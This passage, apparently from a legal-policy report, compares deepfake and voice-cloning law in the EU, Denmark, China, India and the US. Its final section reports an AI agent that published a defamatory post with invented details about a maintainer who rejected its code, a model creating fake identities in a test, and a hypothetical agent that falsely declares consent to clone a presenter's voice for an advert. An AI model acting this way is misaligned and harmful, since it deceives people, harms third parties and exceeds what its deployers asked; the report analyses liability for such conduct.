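The ministry's main purpose is to get fakes removed, and for that it relies on an existing EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Act tells platforms how to handle complaints about illegal material but mostly does not define what is illegal. Section 73a would supply the definition. Under Article 16 of the Act, a complaint works like this:

1. The person copied, or anyone else, sends the platform an electronic notice. It gives the clip's exact location, the sender's name and email address, a reasoned explanation of why the clip is illegal and a statement of good faith.
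2. The platform confirms that it has received the notice and makes a decision. It must be timely, diligent and objective, but has no fixed deadline.
3. If a diligent platform could see that the clip is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the notice gives it actual knowledge. It must then act quickly to keep its safe harbour.
4. The platform tells the sender what it decided. If it restricts the clip, it also gives the uploader its reasons.
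5. On all but the smallest platforms, either side can challenge the decision for at least six months through a free internal appeal, and can also go to an independent dispute body.

The Danish bill would help most with the notice's reasoned explanation. At present, a Dane whose voice appears in a non-commercial clip must persuade a moderator that unwritten legal principles forbid it. Under section 73a, that person could simply state in the notice that the clip is a realistic imitation and that they never agreed to it. Karttunen reports that Danish lawyers support the greater legal certainty, and that the country's media council for children expects it to help victims get material taken down.

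A notice about a satirical clip is less likely to succeed, because a moderator would have to decide whether the clip was mainly satirical and whether it could seriously endanger anyone. That may well require a detailed legal examination, which the Digital Services Act does not expect of platforms. If so, the notice would not give the platform actual knowledge of illegal content, and the platform could leave the clip up without losing its safe harbour. This protects satirists somewhat better than the NO FAKES Act would, and uploaders can also appeal, a remedy that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. But the protection for satire also gives abusers a reason to disguise a fake as satire.

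People who want damages as well as removal would still have to identify the uploader. The draft has no equivalent of the NO FAKES Act's subpoena, so they could get identifying information only as far as other Danish and EU rules allow.

The other weakness is that a large platform could comply by blocking the clip only for users in Denmark, as Karttunen points out. A Danish teacher's pupils might no longer see a fake of her, but her relatives in Sweden still could. Similar laws elsewhere would reduce this problem. Every member state except Hungary has signed a declaration that citizens need protection against digital replicas made without consent, and Denmark's culture minister at the time said that Ireland planned to follow the Danish rules. But the declaration does not make a clip illegal, and several governments told Denmark that deepfakes raise issues well beyond copyright.

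France and Italy have chosen criminal law. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes a French offence of distributing AI-generated images or speech of a person without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled. Italy's 2025 AI law also criminalised some unlawful distribution of AI-generated content. The Digital Services Act covers material that is illegal under national law, so people in these countries can use the same complaint procedure, but they have to satisfy different tests.

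### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act addresses a separate problem by requiring people to disclose deepfakes, whether or not the person shown has agreed to them. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered audio, images or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear genuine.

Article 50 gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider is, broadly, whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, so that software can detect that the material is artificial. Ordinary editing tools that do not substantially change their input are exempt.

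A deployer who uses AI to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can do this in a way that does not spoil the work, for example in a film's credits.

The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in "a personal non-professional activity". A teenager who clones a teacher's voice as a prank therefore has no duty to disclose it under Article 50. The Berlin YouTuber probably would have had that duty, because the videos were used to promote a shop. Providers must mark the audio whatever the customer's purpose, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50.

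These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators had agreed in May to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, but deployers got no extra time. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The person copied can complain to these authorities, but Article 50 does not entitle that person to compensation or to have the clip removed.

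The Danish draft fits poorly with the AI Act's labelling rule. According to the ministry's notes, a clearly labelled imitation would not normally confuse anyone, so it would usually fall outside the Danish ban. A company that cloned an actor for an advert and labelled the result, as Article 50 of the AI Act requires, could then argue that section 73a did not require the actor's consent. The Commission asked Denmark to change this, saying that a label should not affect whether an imitation counts as realistic, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* (2026).

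The Commission is right if the purpose is to give people control over their own voices and faces. A label tells viewers that Lehmann did not record the narration, but the YouTuber still benefits from his voice. The draft's approach is also hard to reconcile with Stampe's complaint about a video of herself, since her objection did not depend on whether viewers had been warned.

But following the Commission's advice would make the ban considerably broader. It would then cover labelled fan films and labelled historical reconstructions, which deceive no one and aren't necessarily satire. If parliament makes that change, it should also consider an exception for harmless creative work. Otherwise, many Danes who label their videos honestly will still need permission from everyone they imitate.

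## China and India: identity checks and orders against unknown defendants

Denmark's bill would give people a right against fakes but no new way to find out who posted them. China and India address this problem in different ways. China requires AI services to check users' identities before they make anything. Indian judges issue orders against people nobody has identified yet, and tell platforms to disclose any information they have about those people.

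### The Beijing voice ruling

China's Civil Code protects a person's portrait, and Article 1023 extends that protection to their voice. Under Article 1019, nobody may make, use or publish a portrait without the person's consent unless another law allows it. Together, the two articles seem to forbid making a clone without consent even if it is kept private, which Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the NO FAKES Act and the Danish bill all allow.

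The leading case began when a voice actor surnamed Yin noticed that videos on short-video sites had narration in her voice that she had never recorded. According to SHINE's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*, an app was selling the voice under the name "Moxiaoxuan". Yin sued five companies. A case summary from WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, calls them A to E and describes the chain like this:

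1. Yin recorded audio for Company A, which passed it to Company B.
2. Company B used the audio to build software that could read any text in her voice, and sold it.
3. Company C bought the software and built it into its own product.
4. Users of that product posted the videos that Yin came across.

On 23 April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin. It ordered Companies A and B to pay her a total of 250,000 yuan (about $34,500); she had asked for 600,000 yuan. Company A had rights in the recordings, but the court held that these did not entitle it to license her voice for AI processing. The court also ordered Companies B and C to apologise. An apology is a formal remedy in China, and if a defendant refuses to make one, the court can publish the judgment at the defendant's expense.

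Company C infringed regardless of what it knew, but it paid no compensation because it had bought the software at a reasonable price and had reason to think that Yin had agreed. New York's law is harsher on such a customer, as Judge Oetken pointed out in the Lovo case. The Beijing approach is fairer to an honest buyer, but it gives app makers little reason to ask for proof of the actor's consent if the price looks normal.

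The test for infringement was whether listeners could connect the voice with Yin from its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. Those listeners could be the general public or only people in a relevant field, so Yin, unlike Bette Midler in California, did not have to be famous. A teacher whose pupils recognise her cloned voice might also meet this test, although Yin's case did not settle that.

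Nobody appealed, so the ruling is final, according to ciplawyer.cn's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024). In May 2025, China's Supreme People's Court included the ruling in a list of "typical cases". The National Law Review compares this to an American court marking a decision as precedent, since the listing signals to lower courts how to decide similar disputes.

### Names, consent and labels

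Yin could trace the clone from the videos to the app and then to the company she had worked for. China's identity rules are more useful when a stranger made the clone. Since January 2023, services that use AI to make or alter media have had to verify each user with a mobile number, an identity card number, a company registration number or the national online identity system, and they must not let unverified users publish. Chinese phone companies also have to check a customer's identity before activating a SIM card, so a phone number normally leads to a named person. Most of the cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested asked users for far less identifying information.

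The consent rule is weaker. A service that can edit faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but it does not have to contact the person itself. A user can therefore lie about having consent, just as an ElevenLabs customer could by ticking a box, although the Chinese service should at least know who that user is.

The 2023 rules also required a clear label on imitated voices. Under measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, AI-generated audio must carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code. Like the EU's AI Act, the measures require a hidden mark that software can read. Social media platforms must check each upload's metadata for that mark and tell viewers whether the material is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be AI-made.

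Users can ask for a file without the audible label, and the service may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling. It must then record who received the file and keep that record for at least six months. This requirement may be the most useful part of the measures for finding an impersonator, because anyone trying to deceive people has an obvious reason to ask for an unlabelled clip.

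In April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on "digital virtual humans", such as the computer-made presenters who sell goods in livestreams. A company would need separate consent before using someone's sensitive personal information to model them, and would have to delete the information if they withdrew consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. Videos would probably have to show a label throughout, according to a commentary on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles. Providers would also have to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in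 Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* records no adoption since.

All these rules apply to services, so they do not cover a model on a private laptop. Alibaba has to verify people who use its voice tools online in China, but it cannot do the same for someone who downloads Qwen3-TTS. That person still has to post a cloned clip somewhere, and Chinese social media companies must also verify their users. If the person whose voice was cloned sues the platform, a court can order it to disclose the uploader's name, contact details and network address. This should identify the uploader unless they rented or stole an account, or posted the clip on a foreign site.

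### What the enforcement figures show

In June 2025 the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts, and removed more than 960,000 items. That November it said that platforms had removed more than 8,700 items and penalised more than 11,000 accounts in a drive against the impersonation of public figures in online marketing. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that Beijing's market regulator had handled its first case over AI-forged images of well-known people in adverts.

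These figures do not show how many impersonators the identity checks helped to find, or how many victims received money. Some of the 11,000 accounts may have used only a celebrity's name and photograph. If most of the accounts went through the required checks, the figures suggest that many people will impersonate a celebrity even when the platform knows their name. More than three years after the identity rule took effect, CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) describes infringers "evading traditional enforcement mechanisms".

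### The cost to anonymity

Identity checks make satirists as easy to trace as fraudsters, and China punishes people for what they write about its leaders. When the government proposed the national online identity system in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that it would make everything people do online easier to monitor. The social media site Weibo removed her post.

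Chinese officials reply that people can still use pseudonyms in public, because only the platform needs to know their names. They also say that the voluntary national system, which started in July 2025, protects privacy because a platform can confirm that a user is real without seeing the user's name or identity number. Both points are fair when the concern is strangers or careless companies, but they don't help someone who is afraid of the government, because the police help run the system.

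The benefits of identity checks may also be smaller than they look. From 2007, South Korea made large websites verify the identity of people who posted comments, until its Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in 2012. The court found no clear fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. China blocks many foreign sites, so its users have fewer alternatives, but that also makes the loss of anonymity worse.

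### How Indian courts protect celebrities without a statute

India has no statute on personality rights, so judges protect them through other law, including the constitutional right to life and liberty, which Indian courts interpret as covering privacy and dignity. The film star Akshay Kumar relied on that right and on a performer's moral rights when he sued in the Bombay High Court (*Akshay Kumar vs John Doe*, 2025). Other stars also sue for passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers about who makes or endorses a product.

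The actor Amitabh Bachchan won an early order of this kind from the Delhi High Court in November 2022, against people using his fame to promote their goods and services. In September 2023 the same court protected the actor Anil Kapoor's name, voice and image, including against AI-made copies. The court accepted that news, satire and genuine criticism are lawful, but held that a use becomes illegal if it "results in tarnishment, blackening or jeopardises the individual's personality". This standard is worrying for critics because accurate criticism can also tarnish someone.

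Arijit Singh, one of India's most popular playback singers, sued over AI tools that could make other people's singing sound like his. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court held in an interim order that supplying a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. The order had no limit like the ELVIS Act's "primary purpose" test, so taken literally it could cover a general cloning model. A court that heard from the developer of such a model might well confine the rule to tools that offer a named singer's voice.

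### An order against unknown defendants

On 9 September 2025, Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, an actor and Amitabh Bachchan's daughter-in-law, obtained a Delhi High Court order against people not yet identified, in *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan versus Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors*. She had sued nine named defendants, including T-shirt sellers, two YouTube channels with deepfakes of her, and a chatbot that made sexual remarks while posing as her. She also sued Google, two government departments, and anyone else misusing her identity. Indian lawyers call unidentified defendants "John Doe" or "Ashok Kumar".

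| Who | What they had to do | Time allowed after notice |
|---|---|---|
| The nine named defendants and all unknown ones | Stop using her name, image or other identifying attributes without consent | None stated |
| An online marketplace, also one of the nine | Remove listed links | 72 hours |
| | Give the court the sellers' details | 7 days |
| Google | Remove listed YouTube links | 72 hours |
| | Give the court the uploaders' details | 7 days |
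| Two government departments | Order the blocking of other listed links | 7 days |

The details included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP address logs. Google and the marketplace had to file them under seal or with a password, which is more careful than the NO FAKES Act's subpoena procedure. A judge had also reviewed the claim before they had to disclose anything, which the bill would not require.

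Once a platform supplies the details, the claimant can name the unknown defendant. In a similar case, the Delhi High Court (2025) gave the claimant two weeks after receiving the details to amend the list of parties. Until they have the details, some claimants sue the account itself. The cricketer Abhishek Sharma listed several Instagram and Facebook accounts as defendants, with Meta's office near Delhi as their address, in the Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026). When Rai Bachchan did much the same with the two YouTube channels, Google's lawyer objected but agreed to hand over their details within seven days.

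An order against everyone is hard to enforce against individuals. Under Indian law, civil contempt requires wilful disobedience, so a court could hardly punish a stranger who had never heard of the order. If the uploader used a false name and hid their internet address, the platform's records may not identify them. The order is still useful because Google and the marketplace have to remove the listed links even if nobody finds the people responsible.

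### Adding new links

Rai Bachchan's order required platforms to remove only the links in her lists. If someone posted a new deepfake the next day, the ban would cover that person as another unknown defendant, but the order would not require Google to remove the video. She would have to complain to YouTube or go back to court.

Later orders deal with part of this problem. In August 2026 Alakh Pandey, founder of the education company PhysicsWallah, obtained permission to report new websites directly to internet providers and domain name registrars. As Srivastava reports in *Personality rights cannot be used to stifle freedom of expression, satire*, these companies only verify whether a reported site copies or redirects to one the court has already restrained. They do not decide whether its content is lawful, because Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani did not want to delegate that decision.

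This works well against a pirate who moves the same website to a new address, but badly against voice cloning, because a stranger's new clip is not a copy of a website covered by the order, however closely it imitates Pandey. Letting companies block anything in his voice would solve that problem, but they would then have to decide for themselves what counts as satire or news.

### Three hours to remove a clip

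On 10 February 2026, India's government amended the IT Rules, which set the conditions for platforms' safe harbour. Since 20 February, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice. Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) notes that the new limit is not confined to AI-made material.

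People can also complain directly to a platform about nude images of themselves or electronic impersonation, including altered pictures. The platform then has two hours to act, down from 24. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, this is probably more useful than any Delhi High Court order.

If a clip gets half of its remaining views every 12 hours, removing it 36 hours after posting would prevent about 13% of its views, and removing it after three hours would prevent about 84%. The time allowed for removal starts only when the notice arrives, so a victim who needs a court order first may gain little from faster removal.

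The amendments also require AI services to label realistic synthetic material and attach information about its origin, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated, check their answers by technical means and label the upload if it is. Obhan, in *India's new deepfake regulation*, notes that companies had barely ten days to prepare, although the government had consulted on a draft the previous October.

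Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* questions whether a three-hour limit is feasible or compatible with due process and free expression. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objects that three hours leaves no time for proper human review. It also says the rules let platforms reveal a user's identity to a private complainant without a judge's approval. That would help victims quickly identify whoever made a clone, but stalkers could use it just as easily to identify their targets.

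X had already challenged Sahyog, the government's online portal for sending removal notices. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025, and X said it would appeal. The dispute matters more under the three-hour limit, because a platform that doubts a notice now has almost no time to question it.

### Broad orders and missing defendants

The Delhi High Court granted Rai Bachchan's order *ex parte*, without hearing the people it restrained. Google's lawyer was there, but the YouTubers and T-shirt sellers were not. Under Indian procedure, a court should try to decide the application within 30 days of granting an *ex parte* order, but the next hearing before the judge was four months away.

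The order was also very broad. It covered any use of her identity for "commercial and / or personal gain and / or otherwise", and any AI-made content that diluted her "public persona", with no exception for satire or news. An anonymous satirist could ask the court to change the order, but would probably have to give their name to do so.

Supporters reply that nobody can invite an unidentified person to a hearing, and that a deepfake may reach millions of people while the court waits. The orders are also temporary, and some claimants warn the defendants they can identify. In another case, the Delhi High Court (2025) recorded a lawyer's statement that every defendant except John Doe had received the papers in advance. These arguments support removing specific videos that a judge has had a chance to examine, but they only weakly support the general ban, because Google could have removed the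 listed links without it.

A temporary order can also last several years. Amitabh Bachchan won his interim order in 2022, and in November 2026 the court gave final judgment in what appears to be the same suit, according to *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants* (Thapliyal, 2026).

Some judges now share the critics' concerns. In August 2026, Justice Bhambhani ordered the removal of pornographic material about the actor Janhvi Kapoor but refused to ban her fan pages. He has since picked three suits, by Kapoor, the actor Vivek Oberoi and Amitabh Bachchan's granddaughter Aaradhya, to decide what personality rights cover. At a September hearing he asked, "Should we ban all fans?" (Srivastava, *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together*). Gautam Bhatia, a lawyer appointed to advise the court, has argued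 that Indian law does not recognise a free-standing personality claim backed by a broad order against unknown people, according to Thapliyal (2026), *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Other judges have continued to grant orders. In October, one judge protected Kangana Ranaut, an actor and member of parliament, against deepfakes and manipulated material. *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026) also mentions false quotes. A politician has every right to object to invented quotations, but an order that also covers unknown people could discourage them from mocking her. An American court would probably be reluctant to grant such an order.

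Most of the known winners are famous, and the court's reasoning favours them. The judge in Rai Bachchan's case relied on her celebrity, her goodwill and the public's trust in brands she endorses. He also mentioned her right to live with dignity, which does not depend on fame. Bhatia told the court that being recognisable should matter for a commercial claim, but that claims based on privacy, dignity or defamation should work the same way for everyone. If Bhambhani agrees, a teacher could get the same protection against a humiliating clone as a film star. The teacher would still need to pay lawyers to go to the High Court, and to return there when the next clip appeared.

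## AI agents that impersonate someone without being told to

Someone asked for most of the copies in these cases. Steve Kramer ordered a fake Biden, and Grok's users typed in what they wanted to see. But an AI agent could choose to impersonate someone as a way to reach an ordinary goal set by its deployer.

There appears to be no documented case of an agent cloning a real person's voice or face without instructions. Reports of voice cloning still describe human scammers, and *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) covers a typical case. But an uninstructed clone would be easy to miss, because it would sound the same as one somebody ordered, and often only the deployer's records could show the difference.

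### The nearest incidents

The closest known incident happened in February 2026, when an AI agent posting as "MJ Rathbun" submitted a code change to matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, with some invented details.

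The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Shambaugh wrote at the time that whoever deployed such an agent was responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it ran on was "impossible" in practice.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh set out the operator's account in a later post, which said the agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. It had its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported someone's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went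 online, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and its "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and the speed of its writing support his view. But the only independent records of what it did come from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and the operator had good reason to play down their own part.

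Rathbun attacked Shambaugh by name but did not copy his voice or face, so defamation law fits the incident better than digital replica laws. The incident is still a useful precedent because the operator gave a harmless instruction, the agent apparently chose a harmful way to follow it, and Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also reported in 2026 that a model had created fake online identities during a test. Separately, OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The company declined to say whether the images identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Most of the laws in this area would not apply to a leaked photograph, because it is not a digital replica. But an agent that can open accounts could open one with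 a cloning service that requires users only to tick a box.

### One advert, three deployers

In scenario A, a kitchen retailer gives an AI agent an advertising budget and tells it to raise sales. The agent works out that people in the area trust the presenter of the local radio breakfast show. It downloads clips of her programme, pays for a cloning service, ticks a box to declare that it has permission, and posts an advert in her voice on a video site. Nobody at the retailer sees the advert before it goes up.

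In scenario B, the agent makes the same advert for an online shop that gives no name or address. The person running the agent uses a company's hosted model and signed up for it under a false name. In scenario C, the owner of a similar shop runs the agent and the cloning tool on open-weight models, and nobody can find the owner.

The table assumes that each law applies to the advert, and that the NO FAKES Act and the Danish bill have passed.

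| Law | Defendant | Is the knowledge requirement met? | Remedy in A (named company) | Remedy in B (anonymous customer) | Remedy in C (missing owner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York publicity law | Whoever used the voice to advertise | None to meet, except for punitive damages | Order to stop; compensation | The same, if she can identify the customer | Only what the platform chooses to do |
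| California publicity law | Whoever knowingly used it | Probably not until she complains | For later use, $750 or her losses if greater, plus profits | The same, if she can identify the customer | Only what the platform chooses to do |
| ELVIS Act | Whoever knowingly used or published it | Probably not until she complains | For later use, an order to stop, and losses or profits | The same, if she can identify the customer | Only what the platform chooses to do |
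| NO FAKES bill | Whoever published it | Only if the deployer knew or wilfully avoided knowing | Possibly nothing if the company removes it promptly; otherwise at least $25,000 | Takedown; subpoena to the platform; at least $5,000 from an individual who knew | Takedown; the subpoena may find only false details |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | None, because the advert is not an intimate image | Does not arise | None | None | None |
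| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | The deployer, for not disclosing the deepfake | None stated | A regulator can fine the company; nothing for her | The same, if the regulator can identify the customer | No one to fine for the missing disclosure |
| Danish bill | Whoever published it | None for removal; damages generally need fault | Removal; damages if the company was careless | Removal by the platform; damages if she can identify a careless customer | Removal by the platform |

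If the agent had made a sexual image of the presenter, the TAKE IT DOWN Act would require platforms to remove it within 48 hours of her request in all three scenarios. But prosecutors could not convict a deployer who did not know about the image.

New York law gives the presenter her best claim against the retailer, because she would not have to prove that it knew about her voice. The retailer paid for the advert, which sold its kitchens, so it would have only a weak argument that the agent, not the company, "used" her voice.

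In California and Tennessee, the retailer can truthfully say that nobody at the company knew the advert contained a voice. The woman whose voice it imitates would have a claim only if the company left the advert up after she complained, and by then it may already have had most of its effect.

If the agent also bought time on a local radio station, the station could be liable under Tennessee's rule for media companies because it reasonably should have known that the advert used her voice without permission. Its staff might well recognise a rival's breakfast presenter. Oddly, the station could therefore be liable for the first broadcast when the company that profited from it was not.

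### When not looking counts as knowing

The NO FAKES bill treats a deployer who wilfully avoids knowledge like one who has it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A retailer that never checked its adverts would probably not meet that test, but it probably would if it had switched off the agent's reports after receiving complaints about two other presenters.

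Rathbun's operator would fall somewhere in between. Telling the agent "You respond, dont ask me" was a deliberate choice not to supervise it, but it does not show that the operator expected an attack. A court would need to see what the agent had reported earlier. The same goes for a retailer whose agent sent a daily summary that nobody opened. An unread report that the agent had copied a presenter is good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of actual knowledge.

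Judge Seeborg was stricter in *Bouck*, where he rejected Meta's plea of ignorance, but he thought the adverts in that case were obviously fraudulent. Nothing in the kitchen advert shows that the presenter has not agreed to it, so software reviewing it might find nothing wrong.

The bill's exemption for prompt removal also leaves a gap. Read literally, the text that the U.S. Senate committee approved would protect even a retailer that wilfully avoided looking, as long as it took the advert down quickly once told. A judge might reject that reading because the words about wilful avoidance would then have little effect on such companies. Congress could settle this by denying the exemption to anyone who wilfully avoided knowing.

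### The anonymous customer and the missing owner

In scenario B, the presenter may have two sources for the operator's name. The video site has a record of which account posted the advert, and the company hosting the model may have payment details and a log of the agent's work. But the advert may not reveal which company hosted the model, and if the operator switched between companies, as Rathbun's did, the evidence would be split among them.

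The hosting company would be a more convenient defendant, but neither the NO FAKES bill nor Tennessee's tool clause is likely to cover the supplier of a general model. If she finds the customer instead, the customer can reply that they only told the agent to promote the shop, which is the same argument about knowledge she would face from the kitchen retailer.

If the agent's owner cannot be found, the person it impersonates can realistically hope only to have the clip removed. The agent may still be running, and if its goal is to sell, it could respond to the takedown by posting a new version from a new account. The digital fingerprints used under the NO FAKES bill would not match a newly generated clip. A court could order the unknown owner to stop, but the agent would keep running until somebody switched it off, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

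The NO FAKES bill's counter-notice rule would work well against an unattended agent, because an agent cannot sign a counter-notice in front of a notary. Unless a human signed one, the clip would stay offline.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

The word "agent" is misleading here because, in American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. A legal person must be able to hold rights and owe duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

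Treating software as an instrument makes it easy to attribute its acts. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. Contract law has also treated software as an instrument for decades. In Connecticut, for example, two companies' software can make a binding contract that no human at either company has read.

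Knowledge is harder to attribute to the retailer. If a human marketing manager had cloned the presenter as part of the job, the retailer would normally be liable under the rule of *respondeat superior*, and a court would usually treat what the manager knew as the company's knowledge. An AI agent may hold the same information, but the law does not recognise it as able to know things on the company's behalf. The retailer would therefore be safer under California's statute if it replaced the manager with software, even though the presenter would suffer the same wrong.

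Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, object to results like this one, arguing that nobody should owe a lower duty of care for using an AI agent instead of a human one. Courts could apply employer liability by analogy, without deciding that the software is an employee. The kitchen advert would be an easy case, because advertising was a natural way to do what the retailer asked for. An agent that broke into a rival's computers to raise sales would be a harder case, since employers often avoid liability when an employee goes far outside the job.

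Employer-style liability is less suitable for the company hosting the anonymous customer's agent, because that company did not set the goal and may have earned only a few dollars from the work. Holding it liable for every customer's agent, however careful it had been, would go well beyond what employers face.

### Negligence

The presenter could avoid the question of what the retailer knew by suing for negligence. She would argue that a reasonable company would have a person review adverts before they ran, or would stop its software from using a recognisable voice without written permission. Either precaution would cost little. The retailer would reply that it could not have foreseen an impersonation, and could currently point out that nobody had documented one, but this defence will weaken after the first few cases.

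Her bigger problem is that American courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss or distress without physical injury or property damage. A judge might also hesitate to let her recover for carelessness when the state's legislature chose to require a knowing use.

Ayres and Balkin would extend negligence to the companies behind the model. They compare a badly designed AI system to a defective product, and courts often judge product designs by weighing their risks against their benefits. Under their proposal, a company that hosts an AI system for others would have to make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it might cause harm. This could support a claim against the hosting company in scenario B. The NO FAKES bill protects general tools only from liability under the bill, so that protection alone would not block a negligence claim under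 state law.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

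The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant who had won with the argument that the law bars, and it cited Air Canada as one that had tried and failed. The Organization for Social Media Safety, a sponsor of the bill, replied that Californians should not have to wait through decades of lawsuits to find out whether the argument would succeed.

AB 316 would help the presenter little. The retailer could no longer say that the agent alone was to blame, but she would still have to prove that the company knowingly used her voice. Knowledge is part of her claim, not a defence to it, and the committee's analysis notes that claimants must still establish every element of their case. The retailer would therefore have the stronger position if she argued that "we didn't know, because the software chose the voice" is the banned defence in different words.

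Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that AB 316 would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text addresses this by allowing evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the retailer and the agent's developer could still blame each other. AB 316 is most useful in a negligence case, where it would stop a company from arguing that the agent's independent decision broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm. Even then, the company could argue that the decision was unforeseeable.

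### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will allow claims against AI developers without proof that they knew about the problem or were careless. It makes manufacturers liable for damage that their defective products cause, and it applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

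The directive covers only certain harms, which limits its use when an agent impersonates someone without being told to. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists these harms as death and personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy cannot support a claim by themselves. The presenter could not recover a lost advertising fee, or get compensation because she hated hearing her voice used to sell kitchens.

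Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Suppose an agent circulated a clone of a teacher making racist remarks, and she needed treatment for depression as a result. She could claim for the illness and for the earnings she lost because of it. She could not claim if she had only felt humiliated and angry.

The teacher would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. Once she showed that her claim was plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer didn't comply, the court would presume that the agent was defective. The court would also have to presume a defect if she showed that one was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove.

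Under the directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. An agent that clones a stranger's voice or likeness when asked to improve a school's website would be easier to call defective than a cloning tool that did what its user wanted. Any carelessness by the school would not reduce the developer's liability to the stranger. The school would not normally be liable under the directive, because it used the product but did not make it.

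Some open-weight models may be exempt, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's model would be exempt, but a company that releases a model for free to attract customers might not be, because the directive treats free products as commercial if a business supplies them in the course of its trade. Mistral's Voxtral might also fail to qualify because its licence forbids commercial use, and the directive describes open-source licences as ones that let anyone run and change the software freely.

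A company that builds a hobbyist's model into an agent and sells the agent is liable for defects in the model. This helps a claimant who can identify the product, but if nobody can find the agent or its owner, she may not know which developer to sue.

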